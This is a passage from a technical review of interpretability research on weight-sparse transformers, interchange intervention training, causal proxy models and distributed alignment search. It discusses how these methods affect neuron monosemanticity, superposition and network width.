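Sparse models take 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as dense models of similar ability. Most of the multiplications involve zeros, but graphics processors do them anyway. These chips get most of their speed from units that multiply large, regular blocks of numbers. On Nvidia's H100, those units perform about 989 trillion operations a second, compared with about 60 trillion for the rest of the chip. The slower units can skip scattered zeros, but Gao and colleagues found that this saves time only when fewer than 1% of the weights are non-zero.

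Special hardware would help only partly, because a chip that handles scattered weights needs extra wiring to bring each weight to the right place, which leaves less room for arithmetic. Training also has its own overhead, since the optimiser has to track every position where a weight might return. Many neurons also stop responding to anything. Longer training lowered the loss but generally made the circuits larger, so it doesn't solve the problem.

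Gao and colleagues had trouble keeping their models interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. Qwen3-32B, one of the models in Cammarata's audits, has about 32 billion weights. If only one weight in 1,000 is non-zero, even ten million non-zero weights require matrices with ten billion entries. The team doesn't expect this kind of training to ever produce a frontier model, but they would like to build a series of sparse models up to GPT-3's level of ability and look for patterns that might recur in larger dense models.

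#### Bridges to dense models

A sparse model is more useful if it helps explain an existing dense model. Gao and colleagues therefore trained sparse models together with "bridges" that translate between the dense and sparse models' hidden states. Before every attention and MLP layer, an encoder converts the dense model's hidden state into the sparse model's, and a decoder converts in the other direction. The encoder resembles that of a sparse autoencoder, except that its features also have to work as the hidden state of a functioning model.

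Training rewards accurate translation of hidden states between the dense and sparse models. It also includes predictions that switch models partway through. In some, the dense model processes the text up to some layer, a bridge translates its hidden state, and the sparse model finishes. In others, the sparse model starts and the dense model finishes. In both cases, the final prediction should match the original dense model's.

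The researchers tried this with a four-layer dense model. They found the channel in the paired sparse model that records the type of quotation mark, and set it to its value for a single mark when the text contained a double one. They then translated this change into the dense model's hidden state, which made the dense model much more likely to close the string with a single mark. A similar change to a channel that detects lines starting with words such as "while" also affected punctuation as expected, but the effect was weaker.

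These two examples show that the sparse model can help locate a concept in the dense one. They don't show that both models compute their answers the same way, and training had pushed the models to correspond. Bridges offer a way to read a dense model, but they leave its neurons as mixed as before.

### Testing weights one at a time

A circuit explains what a set of weights does for one task, but the same weights may do something else on other text. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) therefore tested single weights on text like the models' training data. They chose non-zero weights at random from the MLP layers of four models: Gao and colleagues' sparse model, a sparse and a dense model by Drori with the same architecture, and Pythia-70m, a small dense language model.

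For each weight, they compared the model's predictions with and without it and collected the places in the text where the predictions changed most. A language model then wrote 100 short computer programs, each a guess at what those places have in common, such as "the current token is 'import' or 'from'". To score a guess, the researchers switched the weight off everywhere except where the guess applied, and calculated how much of the lost performance this restored:

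recovery = 1 − (loss with the weight on only where the guess applies − normal loss) / (loss with the weight off everywhere − normal loss)

They also tried switching the weight on only where the guess did not apply. A weight passed if switching it on only where its best guess applied restored at least 75% of the lost performance, switching it on only elsewhere restored at most 25%, and the guess applied to no more than half of the text. The strictest version repeated this test on ten new samples of text and required a reliably high average score.

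| Model | Weights passing on the text used for guessing | On new text | Reliably, over ten new samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues, sparse | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Drori, sparse | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Drori, dense | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, dense | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The paper's abstract gives a range of 12 to 31% for sparse models, which doesn't match any of these columns. Drori's two models are the best comparison because they share an architecture and a training set. By the strictest test, the sparse model had about six times as large a share of interpretable weights as the other. The four models ranked in the same order when the researchers used other language models to write the guesses, but the shares changed by up to 30 percentage points, so the absolute figures depend heavily on how good the guesses are.

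This test puts dense models at a disadvantage because they have so many weights that removing one rarely has much effect. Small effects are hard to separate from noise, so a weight with a clear role could still fail. In the sparse models, roughly a quarter of the weights with large effects passed the strictest test, whereas the dense models had hardly any weights with large effects. Drori's dense model has about 50 times as many non-zero weights as its sparse partner. If the percentages hold throughout both models, the dense one contains about eight times as many interpretable weights, mixed in with far more that nobody can explain.

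The test is also fairly lenient about what counts as an explanation. In Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim's examples, the two restored shares nearly always add up to about 1, so the reverse test adds little. The main protection against vague guesses is then the limit on how much text a guess may cover, which is a generous half of all text. In other respects the test is too strict, because the programs use only nearby tokens. For one weight that helps the model avoid closing a string too early, the best guess scored −0.98 when the program could use only the current token and 0.83 when it could also use earlier ones. A weight that depends on meaning, such as whether a phrase refers to a person, would probably fail.

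A guess that passes a test describes when a weight matters but not what it does. Even in the sparsest model, 85% of the non-zero weights failed the strictest test. The paper's conclusion that most parameters in sparse models have an explanation is true only because it counts the zero weights, which need no explanation.

### Small circuits and monosemantic neurons

A small circuit doesn't guarantee monosemantic neurons. A neuron that helps both to close strings and to indent loops could belong to a small circuit for each task, and examining one circuit wouldn't show the neuron's role in the other. Circuits can also be large when neurons are monosemantic, as they would be if each neuron in a dense layer represented one concept but depended on hundreds of other neurons.

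In a short post, *The difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, a member of the OpenAI team distinguishes three kinds of sparsity. Activation sparsity means that each feature is active only occasionally, and circuit sparsity means that most features are not connected to one another. Weight sparsity implies circuit sparsity if we treat the model's neurons and channels as its features. A test of monosemanticity has to determine whether we can treat them that way.

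Gao and colleagues checked the nodes of the string circuit on the full range of training text, beyond the circuit's own task, and found that some, but not all, were exactly monosemantic. The clearest node had positive activations inside double-quoted strings, negative activations inside single-quoted strings and activations close to zero elsewhere, but they chose it as an especially good example. They describe randomly selected nodes only as "somewhat interpretable". In circuits for harder tasks, concepts were still spread over several nodes that also had other functions, though much less than in dense models.

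A neuron can look different when its weights are examined individually. One neuron in Drori's sparse model is strongly positive on verbs of speech such as "whispered" and "announced", so a researcher might call it a speech-verb detector. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim examined the 20 most influential of its 86 incoming weights. Six respond to verbs of speech. Others lower the neuron's activation on verbs of thought such as "believed", and seven respond to commas and full stops. The neuron's most negative activations occur on "is" and "are", which often follow punctuation in these stories. Whether the neuron has one meaning depends on whether those negative activations count, and the same difficulty arises with the positive and negative poles in Cammarata's audits.

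Sparse weights may give much smaller circuits, but researchers can describe a computation in terms of neurons without them, as Arora and colleagues did in ordinary language models.

Barez and colleagues list more monosemantic neurons and much smaller circuits among the benefits of weight-sparse training. The evidence for smaller circuits is much stronger. Gao and colleagues measured circuit size across 20 tasks, but their evidence that neurons are more monosemantic is mostly examples and impressions. They didn't have evaluators do a blind comparison of neurons from sparse and dense models, like the one Elhage and colleagues ran for softmax linear units.

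#### Is a permissive architecture to blame?

In their review, Barez and colleagues use such experiments to argue that superposition is "a consequence of architectural permissiveness" rather than inevitable. An ordinary network doesn't restrict how features share neurons, so training can fit in far more features than there are neurons. If the architecture is responsible, designers can change it. They also conclude from softmax linear units that a local constraint may only move the mixing elsewhere, which they see as a reason to constrain the whole network, as weight-sparse training does.

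This argument explains what makes superposition possible, but not why a network would use it. Elhage and colleagues' toy networks could have shared neurons on dense data too, but didn't. A constraint can prevent sharing, but it doesn't add neurons, and in Gao and colleagues' models the shortage raises the loss. An architecture that permits sharing and a lack of width therefore explain superposition together, which fits the finding that sparse weights work best in wide models.

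Sparse weights don't rule out superposition either. Features that share neurons may need only two incoming weights each, as in the toy network, so a model with very few connections can still mix them. Gao and colleagues suggest that some mixing remains in their models either because sharing among a few nodes is the best solution at any width, or because the models are still too narrow. Their models have thousands of neurons per layer, whereas sparse autoencoders often have millions of features. More width could remove the remaining mixing only if the second explanation is right, and testing that would take sparse models far wider than theirs.

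## Training with counterfactual targets to place a concept in chosen neurons

With penalties on activations or limits on connections, training determines which neuron represents which concept. A researcher who already knows what a network should represent can choose the neurons herself. Suppose a network reads restaurant reviews and predicts a star rating, and the researcher wants neurons 1 to 10 of some layer to represent food quality. During training, she can replace the activations of those ten neurons with the ones from another review, in which the food was bad. The predicted rating should then fall by as much as bad food would lower it. If the ten neurons also represented the noise level, and this affected the rating, the replacement would also bring in the other review's noise level, and the prediction would be wrong.

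Counterfactual supervision trains a network on what its output should be if one concept had a different value and the rest stayed the same. It might reduce mixing without extra neurons, because swapping activations between inputs can expose interference that doesn't show up in ordinary data. Superposition works well when features that share neurons rarely occur together, and swaps can create the missing combinations. In Lecomte and colleagues' network, for example, two features could share one neuron with opposite signs because no input contained both. Suppose a researcher assigns that neuron to the first feature alone, and copies its activation from an input with the first feature into an input with the second. The target output now includes both features, but the neuron can hold only one value, so the network gets the second feature wrong. Training can reduce this loss by moving the second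 feature to another neuron.

But the researcher has to choose the pairs of inputs deliberately. If two independent features are each present in 1% of inputs, they occur together in one input in 10,000, and swaps between random inputs combine them no more often. If she selects pairs so that a quarter of the swaps combine them, the two features are no longer rare in training. When features were common, Elhage and colleagues' toy networks stopped mixing them but left out the ones they had no room for. We should therefore expect counterfactual supervision to reduce mixing in the chosen neurons and, if the layer is already full, to make it represent other features less well.

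### How interchange intervention training works

The standard method comes from Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks*. They wanted to build existing knowledge about a task into a network, and did not present the method as a way to save neurons. It has five steps:

1. Write a causal model, which is a small program that solves the task using named intermediate variables.
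2. Align each variable with a group of neurons that should represent it.
3. Run the network on two inputs, the base and the source. Then run it on the base again, but give the aligned neurons the activations they had on the source. This swap is an interchange intervention.
4. Make the same swap in the causal model, by giving the variable its value from the source. The model's output is the counterfactual target.
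5. Adjust the network's weights to bring its output closer to the target.

Write C(b, s, V) for the causal model's output on base b when variable V has its value from source s, and N(b, s, Π(V)) for the network's output when the neurons aligned with V have their activations from s. The loss is then

L = Σ Loss(C(b, s, V), N(b, s, Π(V)))

where the sum runs over pairs of inputs. Researchers can combine it with the ordinary loss for the task. If L is zero for every pair, the network responds to every swap exactly as the causal model does. Interchange intervention accuracy measures partial success, as the share of swaps after which the network gives the output that the causal model predicts.

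#### Two neurons that compute "and"

Geiger and colleagues illustrate the method with a network that has to say whether two inputs are both true. True counts as 1 and false as 0. Neuron 1 should represent the first input and neuron 2 the second, but each also has a stray weight of 0.05 for the other input:

neuron 1 = 0.45 × first + 0.05 × second

neuron 2 = 0.05 × first + 0.5 × second

The output is the sum of the two neurons minus 1, and a positive output means "true".

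| Inputs | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| True, true | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.05 |
| True, false | 0.45 | 0.05 | −0.50 |
| False, true | 0.05 | 0.50 | −0.45 |
| False, false | 0 | 0 | −1 |

The network is right on all four inputs. When we swap neuron 1 with (false, true) as the base and (true, false) as the source, the causal model has "true" for both variables, so the target is "true". But the network's output is 0.45 + 0.50 − 1 = −0.05, which means "false". No ordinary input produces this pair of activations, so ordinary training could not have revealed the error. With 16 ordered pairs of inputs and two neurons to swap, there are 32 possible swaps. Six fail, so the interchange intervention accuracy is 81.25%.

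One training step on this swap fixes all six, bringing interchange intervention accuracy to 100%. The step raises the weight of 0.45 to 0.5012, the weight of 0.5 to 0.5512 and the bias from −1 to −0.9488. It also slightly increases the two output weights, to 1.0231 and 1.0256. The same swap now gives an output of about 0.13.

The two stray weights are still 0.05, because the inputs they multiply were both zero in this swap. Each neuron therefore still responds a little to the wrong input, despite the perfect score. Accuracy can be perfect even with much heavier mixing. Suppose each neuron has a weight of 1 for its own input and 0.4 for the other, and the output is "true" when the neurons add up to more than 1.9. The total is at least 2 after any swap that should give "true", and at most 1.4 + 0.4 = 1.8 after any that should give "false". All 32 swaps succeed, although each neuron responds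 to the wrong input 40% as strongly as to its own. *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models* required a score above 0.999 on its scale, where these neurons would score 0.71. Further training would probably shrink the stray weights, since the loss is still above zero, but we can't tell from the accuracy whether it has.

Geiger and colleagues note that this network is too small to show the full update. In a deeper network, the correction travels backwards from the output and splits where the swap took place. One part continues through the run on the base and the other through the run on the source. The layers below the swap are used in both runs, so their weights receive both corrections. In the two-neuron network, each neuron has its own incoming weights, so the run on the source corrects neuron 1 and the run on the base corrects neuron 2.

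### Three case studies

#### Digits that point to other digits

Each input in the first task is a two-by-two grid of handwritten digits. The top-left digit is a pointer, with 0 to 3 selecting the top-right digit, 4 to 6 the bottom-left and 7 to 9 the bottom-right. The network, a ResNet18 image classifier, has to name the selected digit. Training left out every grid with certain digits in certain positions, such as a 1, 2 or 3 at the top right, to test whether the network could handle them later.

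Geiger and colleagues divided an early layer into four quadrants and aligned each with the digit below it. They compared interchange intervention training with ordinary training, with label training and with data augmentation. Label training (they call it multi-task training) adds a small classifier that has to read each digit from its quadrant. Data augmentation cuts a quadrant out of one image, pastes it into another, and computes the right answer for the result. The scores on the test set, in percent, were:

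| Training | Correct answers | Interchange intervention accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.00 | 20.60 |
| Labels | 0.00 | 20.50 |
| Data augmentation | 90.90 | 92.00 |
| Swaps | 93.93 | 94.85 |
| Swaps and labels | 96.01 | 96.64 |
| Swaps within the same position only | 0.09 | 16.88 |

The last row matters most for interpreting the others. In the successful version, a swap could move activations between quadrants, such as those for a 2 from the bottom right to the top right. When swaps kept every digit in its position, the network never processed a 2 in the top right and failed like the others. Most of the improvement therefore came from training on digits in new positions, and pasting images together achieved nearly all of it without changing the network's activations directly.

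This task also shows little about separating mixed concepts, because a convolutional network like ResNet18 already keeps information from different parts of an image separate in its early layers. With ordinary training, the network reached 88.8% interchange intervention accuracy on the training set. The method worked only when each quadrant lay directly above its digit, and aligning later layers didn't work.

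#### Commands in a grid world

In the second task, ReaSCAN, a network reads a command such as "walk to the yellow square", looks at a grid of objects, and outputs a sequence of moves. Nothing in this architecture separates the concepts beforehand. Geiger and colleagues took the 75 numbers that the network computes at the noun and assigned 25 each to size, colour and shape. They also divided a later vector of 100 numbers between the vertical and the horizontal distance to the target. The tests used colours, sizes, directions and lengths of route that training had left out in some combination. For example, the network had seen yellow circles and red squares but no command about a yellow square. These are the percentages of fully correct sequences, averaged over three runs:

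| Training | New colour | New size | New direction | New length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 56.0 | 41.7 | 0.0 | 5.7 |
| Labels | 76.9 | 39.5 | 0.0 | 9.1 |
| Swaps | 74.1 | 65.7 | 0.3 | 10.2 |
| Swaps and labels | 80.4 | 74.8 | 14.7 | 25.8 |

Labels worked as well as swaps for colour, but swaps were much better for size. Interchange intervention accuracy followed the same pattern. On new sizes it was 35.6% after ordinary training, 45.8% with labels and 65.2% with swaps. On new colours, labels and swaps were within about two points of each other. Even with swaps and labels together, interchange intervention accuracy was only 11.8% on new directions and 8.5% on new lengths, so the chosen neurons did not reliably function as assigned outside the training conditions. Geiger and colleagues also found that results depended substantially on which neurons they aligned with which variable.

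#### Relations between sentences

The third task is to determine whether one sentence entails another, contradicts it, or does neither. For example, "Every baker happily eats some stale bread" contradicts "some angry baker does not eat some bread". The causal model has one intermediate variable, the relation between the two verb phrases. Geiger and colleagues aligned this variable with activations at the position of the first sentence's verb in BERT, a language model from 2018, and tried six layers.

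Training with swaps brought both ordinary accuracy and interchange intervention accuracy close to 100% when the variable was aligned with layer 6 or later. Aligning it with one of the first few layers gave worse results. Data augmentation also produced nearly perfect answers, but its interchange intervention accuracy was very low. This large difference between networks with equally good answers is the clearest evidence that swaps can determine where a network represents a concept.

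The score measures whether a concept is in the neurons that the researchers chose, and only the first network had learned to put it there. The second network might have represented the relation just as cleanly at a different position, so its score is not evidence that it mixed more concepts. To find out, a researcher would have to search for the relation, for example with a method that keeps the weights frozen and learns where to make the swap.

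### Causal Proxy Models

Few tasks come with a program that solves them, so *Causal Proxy Models for Concept-Based Model Explanations* (Wu, D'Oosterlinck et al., 2022) uses edited texts instead. The texts come from CEBaB, a collection of restaurant reviews. Each review is labelled as positive, negative or giving no opinion on each of four concepts: food, service, noise and ambiance. Crowdworkers also rewrote the reviews, changing one concept at a time.

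A causal proxy model starts as a copy of an existing model that predicts star ratings, and it learns to match the original's predictions on ordinary reviews. In the version that uses swaps, it also processes a review while the neurons assigned to food take their activations from another review, such as one that describes bad food. It learns to match the original model's prediction for a version of the first review that a crowdworker has rewritten to make the food bad. The proxy never receives the rewritten text, so it can learn about the change only through the swapped neurons. A further loss trains a small classifier to predict each concept's label from the neurons assigned to that concept.

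Wu and colleagues then measured how well the proxy predicted the effect of changing a concept. Their error is the distance between the predicted and the actual change in the original model's output scores. For proxies of BERT trained on the crowdworkers' texts, the errors were:

| Method | Error |
|---|---|
| Best earlier method | 0.74 |
| Proxy with swaps and labels | 0.45 |
| Proxy with swaps only | 0.47 |
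| Proxy with labels only | 0.79 |
| Original model, swapped without further training | 0.80 |

Training a classifier to read "food" from the assigned neurons was hardly better than doing nothing. The label could be read from those neurons, but swapping them did not change the prediction correctly. Training with swaps also did better than training a classifier in the three other kinds of model that Wu and colleagues tried. It reduced accuracy little, if at all. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the BERT proxy scored 0.69 at predicting ratings and the original 0.70, and the other three proxies scored between 0.01 lower and 0.03 higher than their originals.

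However, a second version of the proxy also had an error of 0.45, without putting concepts in any particular neurons. It receives the change as an extra token at the end of the review, meaning something like "make the food bad". A low error therefore shows only that a model can predict the effect of a change. The comparison between the rows of the table shows that swaps placed the concept in the chosen neurons.

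### Does anything else stay in the chosen neurons?

Labels alone do not keep other information out of a unit. Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, examine models in which each unit has to predict one named concept. They point out that a unit could encode the entire input and still meet this requirement, since the concept could be read from it. This would explain why labels helped the proxies so little.

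Swaps are stricter because if the food neurons also carry the noise level and the rest of the network uses it, swapping them changes the noise level too and raises the loss. But the neurons can still carry extra information that has no effect on the output, or whose effect is too small to change the answer in the accuracy test. The two-neuron network with stray weights of 0.4 is an example. Its neurons are polysemantic by the usual test of which inputs activate them, although later layers use each for one purpose. They might not count as polysemantic under Barez and colleagues' stricter definition, which also considers a neuron's effects.

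Wu and colleagues' results suggest that some useful information about other concepts remained in a concept's neurons. When they replaced the food neurons' activations with those from a review that doesn't mention food, the correlation between the food label and the predicted rating fell by 57.5%, but the correlations for other concepts changed as well. If the food neurons had represented only food, the swap should not have changed the influence of service. Part of the change could have occurred without such mixing, because reviewers who like the food often like the service, so removing one influence alters both correlations. In another check, they traced which words affected the rating through each group of neurons, using a review that complained about loud music and praised friendly waiters and delicious pasta. After swap training, "loud" stood out for noise and "friendly" and "waiter" for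 service, but "delicious" also counted towards service. This is a single review, but it is consistent with the concepts being mostly separate.

Almudévar and colleagues propose an additional loss that penalises the extra information directly, by requiring each unit's activation to be predictable from its concept alone. For a yes-or-no concept, the loss pulls the activation towards 3 when the concept is present and −3 when it is absent, whatever else the input contains. A researcher could combine this penalty with swaps to cover the information that swaps miss. However, the penalty requires a label for the concept on every input, and it would also remove any useful detail that the label leaves out, such as whether the food was merely good or exceptional.

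#### The neurons that nobody chose

The supervised concept can also influence the output through other neurons. Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *InterpBench*, trained small transformers to follow known programs and found that interchange intervention training often left parts of the computation in unassigned components. The method never swaps those components, so it can't detect this. Suppose a network should compute 3x + 2, and the researcher aligns one component with x. A later, unassigned component could read x from the first and add 2x + 2 to it. Swapping the first component would still always give the right answer.

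Gupta and colleagues address this with strict interchange intervention training, which also swaps the unassigned components and trains the model to keep its output the same. They trained 16 models until all swaps of both kinds gave the right output on separate test data. In these models, swapping an unassigned component had little effect, unlike in models trained without the strict loss. But setting unassigned components to zero still changed the output, because the loss allows them to contribute a constant.

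The components in these experiments were attention heads and entire MLP layers, so a concept could be in the right component and still be spread over all its neurons. Gupta and colleagues say that their models, which perform one task each, have too few features to show superposition. In *Crafting Polysemantic Transformer Benchmarks* (2024), Evan Anders even tried to produce polysemantic neurons with the strict method, by training several known circuits to run through the same MLP layer, but he didn't have time to check whether it worked. Counterfactual supervision separates concepts only between the groups of neurons that the researcher assigns, and the network can still mix any concepts that a group is allowed to represent.

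Anders also suspected that a network could get around the strict loss if training swapped only one unassigned component at a time. Two components could do the same job, and a later layer could ignore whichever one was inconsistent with the rest. He therefore swapped random subsets, including each unassigned component half the time.

Another difficulty is that some variables make the test too easy. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) uses swaps to test GPT-2 before and after additional training meant to concentrate a behaviour in fewer parts. The task is to complete a sentence with the correct one of two names. The paper reports that swapping the heads that write the name into the output gave the predicted answer 99.5% of the time both before and after this training. Swapping the heads that suppress the wrong name, an intermediate step, gave the predicted answer 64.5% of the time before and 93.0%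 after. A high score for a variable close to the output is therefore little evidence of how a network represents earlier steps.

### Concepts must have names, and pairs must exist

Researchers can apply this method only to concepts they have thought of. *Can Neural Networks Learn by Experimenting on Themselves?* (2026) names this as the main difference from its own approach, in which a network changes parts of itself and learns to predict what happens, without being given a causal model. *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (2026) objects that a researcher has to commit to a particular algorithm before studying the network, and that many tasks have no complete algorithm. Without a full list of a language model's features, researchers can't supervise them all.

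Once a causal model has been written as a program, it can compute the target for any ordered pair of inputs, and a thousand inputs form a million such pairs. Without such a program, people have to produce the counterfactuals. CEBaB started with 2,299 reviews, which crowdworkers expanded to 15,089 texts for just four concepts. Five people labelled each text.

Wu and colleagues also tried a cheaper method, pairing a review with another real review that had the same labels except for the concept that should change. This gave them 74,574 pairs, compared with 19,684 from the crowdworkers, but the results were worse. For the BERT proxy that receives the change as a token, the error rose from 0.45 to 0.63. Two reviews that agree about service, noise and ambiance can still differ in price, portion size and style, so the target also changes for reasons other than food.

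Matching also becomes impractical as the list of concepts grows. With four concepts and three possible labels for each, the other three concepts can have 27 combinations. With 20 concepts, the other 19 can have more than a billion, so nearly every review would lack a match. Language models can write the missing texts. Wu and colleagues had GPT-3 produce about 4,000 for roughly $50, and some of the resulting explanations were about as good as the proxies'. Newer models could presumably do this better, but someone still has to name each concept.

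Recent work has mostly used the method where researchers have a short list of variables in mind. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks Applied to Glucose Prediction* (2025) applies it to blood glucose in patients with type 1 diabetes, to make a network rely on the causes of a change rather than on surface correlations. *On the Mechanistic Interpretability of Neural Networks for Causality in Bio-statistics* (2025) describes a version for variables that should have no influence. The source differs from the base only in those variables, and the output has to stay the same after the swap. *CAuSE* (2025) uses the loss in a system that explains classifiers' decisions in ordinary language. These papers use the method for robustness and explanation, and don't address whether a network could manage with fewer neurons.

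### What can happen to the other concepts

Whether a network keeps using a concept that has no assigned neurons depends partly on where the counterfactual targets come from. Suppose a causal model computes the rating from food and service alone, although price matters too. Because its targets don't depend on price, the swap loss pushes the network to ignore price, while the ordinary loss rewards using it. The strict version makes this conflict worse because it penalises any effect of the unassigned neurons, which are the only ones left for price. That version suits networks that perform one fully specified task, like those in *InterpBench*. Wu and colleagues' targets avoid the conflict, at least when the edits are careful, because they come from a model that is given the whole rewritten review, including any mention of price.

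The network still has to represent price somewhere. In Wu and colleagues' BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2 proxies, each of the four supervised concepts had 192 of a vector's 768 entries, leaving none for price. In GPT-2, this was the final layer's vector at the last token, from which the model predicts the rating, so all information about price had to pass through entries assigned to other concepts. Wherever that information was, some swaps would replace it with price information from another review. The network could limit the damage by storing copies in all four groups of entries, since each swap replaces only one group. I expect this would spread an unsupervised concept like price over more neurons than before, which is the opposite of what interpretability researchers want, but nobody seems to have checked.

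When a layer has unassigned neurons, the other concepts can use them. If the layer is already full, those concepts get less room, just as favouring one feature left less room for the other five in the earlier three-dimensional example. Testing only the supervised concepts would not reveal this.

#### Width and supervision together

A search of arXiv found no experiments that vary both network width and counterfactual supervision. In the closest test, Wu and colleagues varied the number of entries assigned to each concept from 1 to 192 without changing the network's size. Larger groups gave better explanations for all three transformers, though the gains shrank as the groups grew. The fourth model, an older design called an LSTM, has a 300-entry vector and did best with 64 entries per concept, not the maximum of 75.

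If counterfactual supervision made extra neurons unnecessary, we might expect a concept with three possible labels to need only a few. Better results with larger groups of neurons wouldn't by themselves show that the concept needs that many, because larger groups could also help by leaving less space for copies of the concept elsewhere in the vector. With a small group, most of the vector is unassigned and can hold copies that the swap doesn't change.

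The other experiments also gave concepts more room than they needed. Geiger and colleagues gave 25 entries to size, which could only be small or big, and in BERT they gave one relation the full 768-entry vector at the verb. They showed that training can place a concept where a researcher wants it when there is plenty of room, which would help with concepts that mix by accident or rotation. The claim that this also works when neurons are scarce is untested.

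Researchers could test this by training toy autoencoders of several widths on 40 known features, with and without swaps for four of them, and measuring each feature's capacity and reading error. If swaps can replace width, a narrow network trained with them should represent all 40 features about as cleanly and accurately as a wider one trained without them. If the four supervised features improve and the other 36 get worse, the swaps have only changed how the network divides its capacity among the features.

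## Finding concepts in untrained networks: how width affects counterfactual tests

Counterfactual targets can also help researchers find where a network with fixed weights represents a concept. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) introduced a method for this called distributed alignment search. It uses the same kind of swap as interchange intervention training, but adjusts only what gets swapped and leaves the network unchanged. A concept can look better separated in a wide network than in a narrow one just because a wider layer gives the search more options.

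### Swapping directions instead of neurons

Geiger and colleagues illustrate the method with another two-neuron network that has to say whether two inputs are both true. This time, the layer rotates its inputs by 20 degrees:

neuron 1 = 0.94 × first − 0.34 × second

neuron 2 = 0.34 × first + 0.94 × second

The output is the sum of the two neurons minus 1.8, and a positive output means "true". The network is right on all four inputs.

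The base input (false, true) gives the activations (−0.34, 0.94), and the source input (true, true) gives (0.60, 1.28). If neuron 1 represented the first input, copying its activation from the source should change the answer to "true". Instead, the output is 0.60 + 0.94 − 1.8 = −0.26, which means "false". Two of the 32 possible swaps fail in this way.

We now rotate the activations back by 20 degrees before swapping. The new first coordinate, 0.94 × neuron 1 + 0.34 × neuron 2, equals the first input, and the new second coordinate equals the second input. In these coordinates, the base is (0, 1) and the source is (1, 1). Swapping the first coordinate gives (1, 1), which becomes (0.60, 1.28) when we undo the rotation, and the output is 0.08, or "true". All 32 swaps now succeed, although the network is unchanged.

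In a larger network, nobody knows the right rotation in advance, so the search starts from an arbitrary one. It assigns the first k rotated coordinates to a variable in the causal model, swaps those coordinates between pairs of inputs, and undoes the rotation. It then runs the rest of the network and compares the output with the causal model's. Gradient descent adjusts the rotation to reduce the error. The researcher still has to choose the layer and the number of coordinates. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) notes that for a vector with 1,024 entries, a full search would repeat this for every k from 1 to 1,024, and proposes a version that learns the number of coordinates along with the rotation.

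### Separate concepts in mixed neurons

The first real test was a task about pairs of objects. The network receives four objects and has to answer "true" if both pairs match or neither does. For example, A, A, B, B is true and A, B, C, C is false. Geiger and colleagues trained networks with three ReLU layers until they solved the task perfectly. They then looked for two yes-or-no variables, one for whether each pair matches. As alternatives, they looked for the first of these variables alone, and for the identity of the first object. These are the interchange intervention accuracies in percent, where guessing would score about 50:

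| Neurons per layer | Coordinates per variable | Both relations, layer 1 | First relation only, layer 1 | First relation only, layer 2 | Identity of first object, layer 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2 | 97 | 85 | 55 | 50 |
| 16 | 8 | 100 | 90 | 56 | 52 |
| 32 | 2 | 93 | 92 | 65 | 52 |
| 32 | 16 | 99 | 99 | 65 | 49 |

Neurons scored much lower than rotated coordinates. Replacing each learned coordinate with its closest neuron gave a score of only 73% for both relations in the first layer. The layer therefore represents the two relations separately, but not in separate neurons. Since each relation has its own coordinates at right angles to the other's, a shortage of dimensions can't explain why the neurons mix them. Rotation or the computation itself is a more likely cause.

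A direct search over groups of neurons scored 60%, which is weak evidence that no group would work. The search tried only groups of neighbouring neurons, and the order of neurons in such a layer is arbitrary. A layer of 32 neurons has about 600 million possible groups of 16, and the search tried 32 of them. The paper also reports the same nine scores for this search on a second, unrelated task, so at least one set is probably a copying error.

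In that second task, a version of BERT judged whether one sentence entails another that differs in a single word. The search found a variable for whether one word entails the other, as "dog" entails "mammal", with 100% accuracy. But a further search inside the same coordinates found the identity of one of the words with up to 98% accuracy. The coordinates probably stored the two words, from which later layers could work out the relation, so a perfect swap score isn't enough to show that a network represents the relation itself. The same check on the matching task scored about 50%, so there the network does seem to represent the relation.

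### What the search finds in a random network

Geiger and colleagues ran the search on networks with random weights to see how much it could achieve without any learned structure. These networks scored 50% on the matching task, the same as guessing. The input always had 16 dimensions, four for each of the four objects, and only the size of the hidden layers changed. The search could not raise interchange intervention accuracy in small networks, but it raised it by about 5% in oversized ones.

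The researchers had predicted this, because more hidden neurons create more random structure to search through. They also took the small gain as a sign that the method can't build a new behaviour out of random weights. Both conclusions are reasonable, but the gain matters more when we compare widths than when we ask whether a single trained network represents a concept. Five points are small compared with a rise from 50% to 100%, but they would be more than half of the rise from 90% to 99% in the table.

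We can count how much freedom the search has. Describing k directions in a layer of N neurons takes kN numbers, but k² of these only change which directions we use to describe the same k-dimensional space. That leaves k(N − k) numbers for the search to adjust:

| Neurons | Coordinates swapped | Adjustable numbers |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 8 | 64 |
| 32 | 16 | 256 |
| 768 | 256 | 131,072 |

Doubling both the width and the number of coordinates quadruples the number of values the search can adjust. The last row describes one variable in BERT, for which the researchers had at most 24,000 training examples. With so many adjustable values, the search can fit chance patterns in the examples as well as real structure.

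#### Comparing widths fairly

The rise from 90% to 99% for the first relation therefore isn't enough to show that the wider layer separates it better. The gain in random networks gives a rough idea of how much of the rise could come from the search alone, but it was measured in oversized layers and may be smaller at 32 neurons. The identity of the first object is another control. If extra freedom were enough to raise scores in a trained network, the score for this variable should have risen too, but in the first layer it stayed near 50% at both widths. Most of the rise for the first relation therefore probably reflects better separation.

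The counterfactual tests don't clearly favour the wider layer. When both widths used two coordinates per variable, the wider layer scored higher for the first relation alone (92% against 85%) but lower for both relations together (93% against 97%). Each score is the best of three runs, measured on the same data used for the search, so differences of a few points mean little.

A fair comparison would run the same search on random and trained networks of each width, and report how much higher the trained networks score. It would also report results for both a fixed number of coordinates and a fixed share of the layer, because these give the wide network different amounts of freedom. Recent benchmarks use a different control, swapping random coordinates in a trained network. This shows what score to expect from an untargeted swap, but doesn't account for how much searching raises the score.

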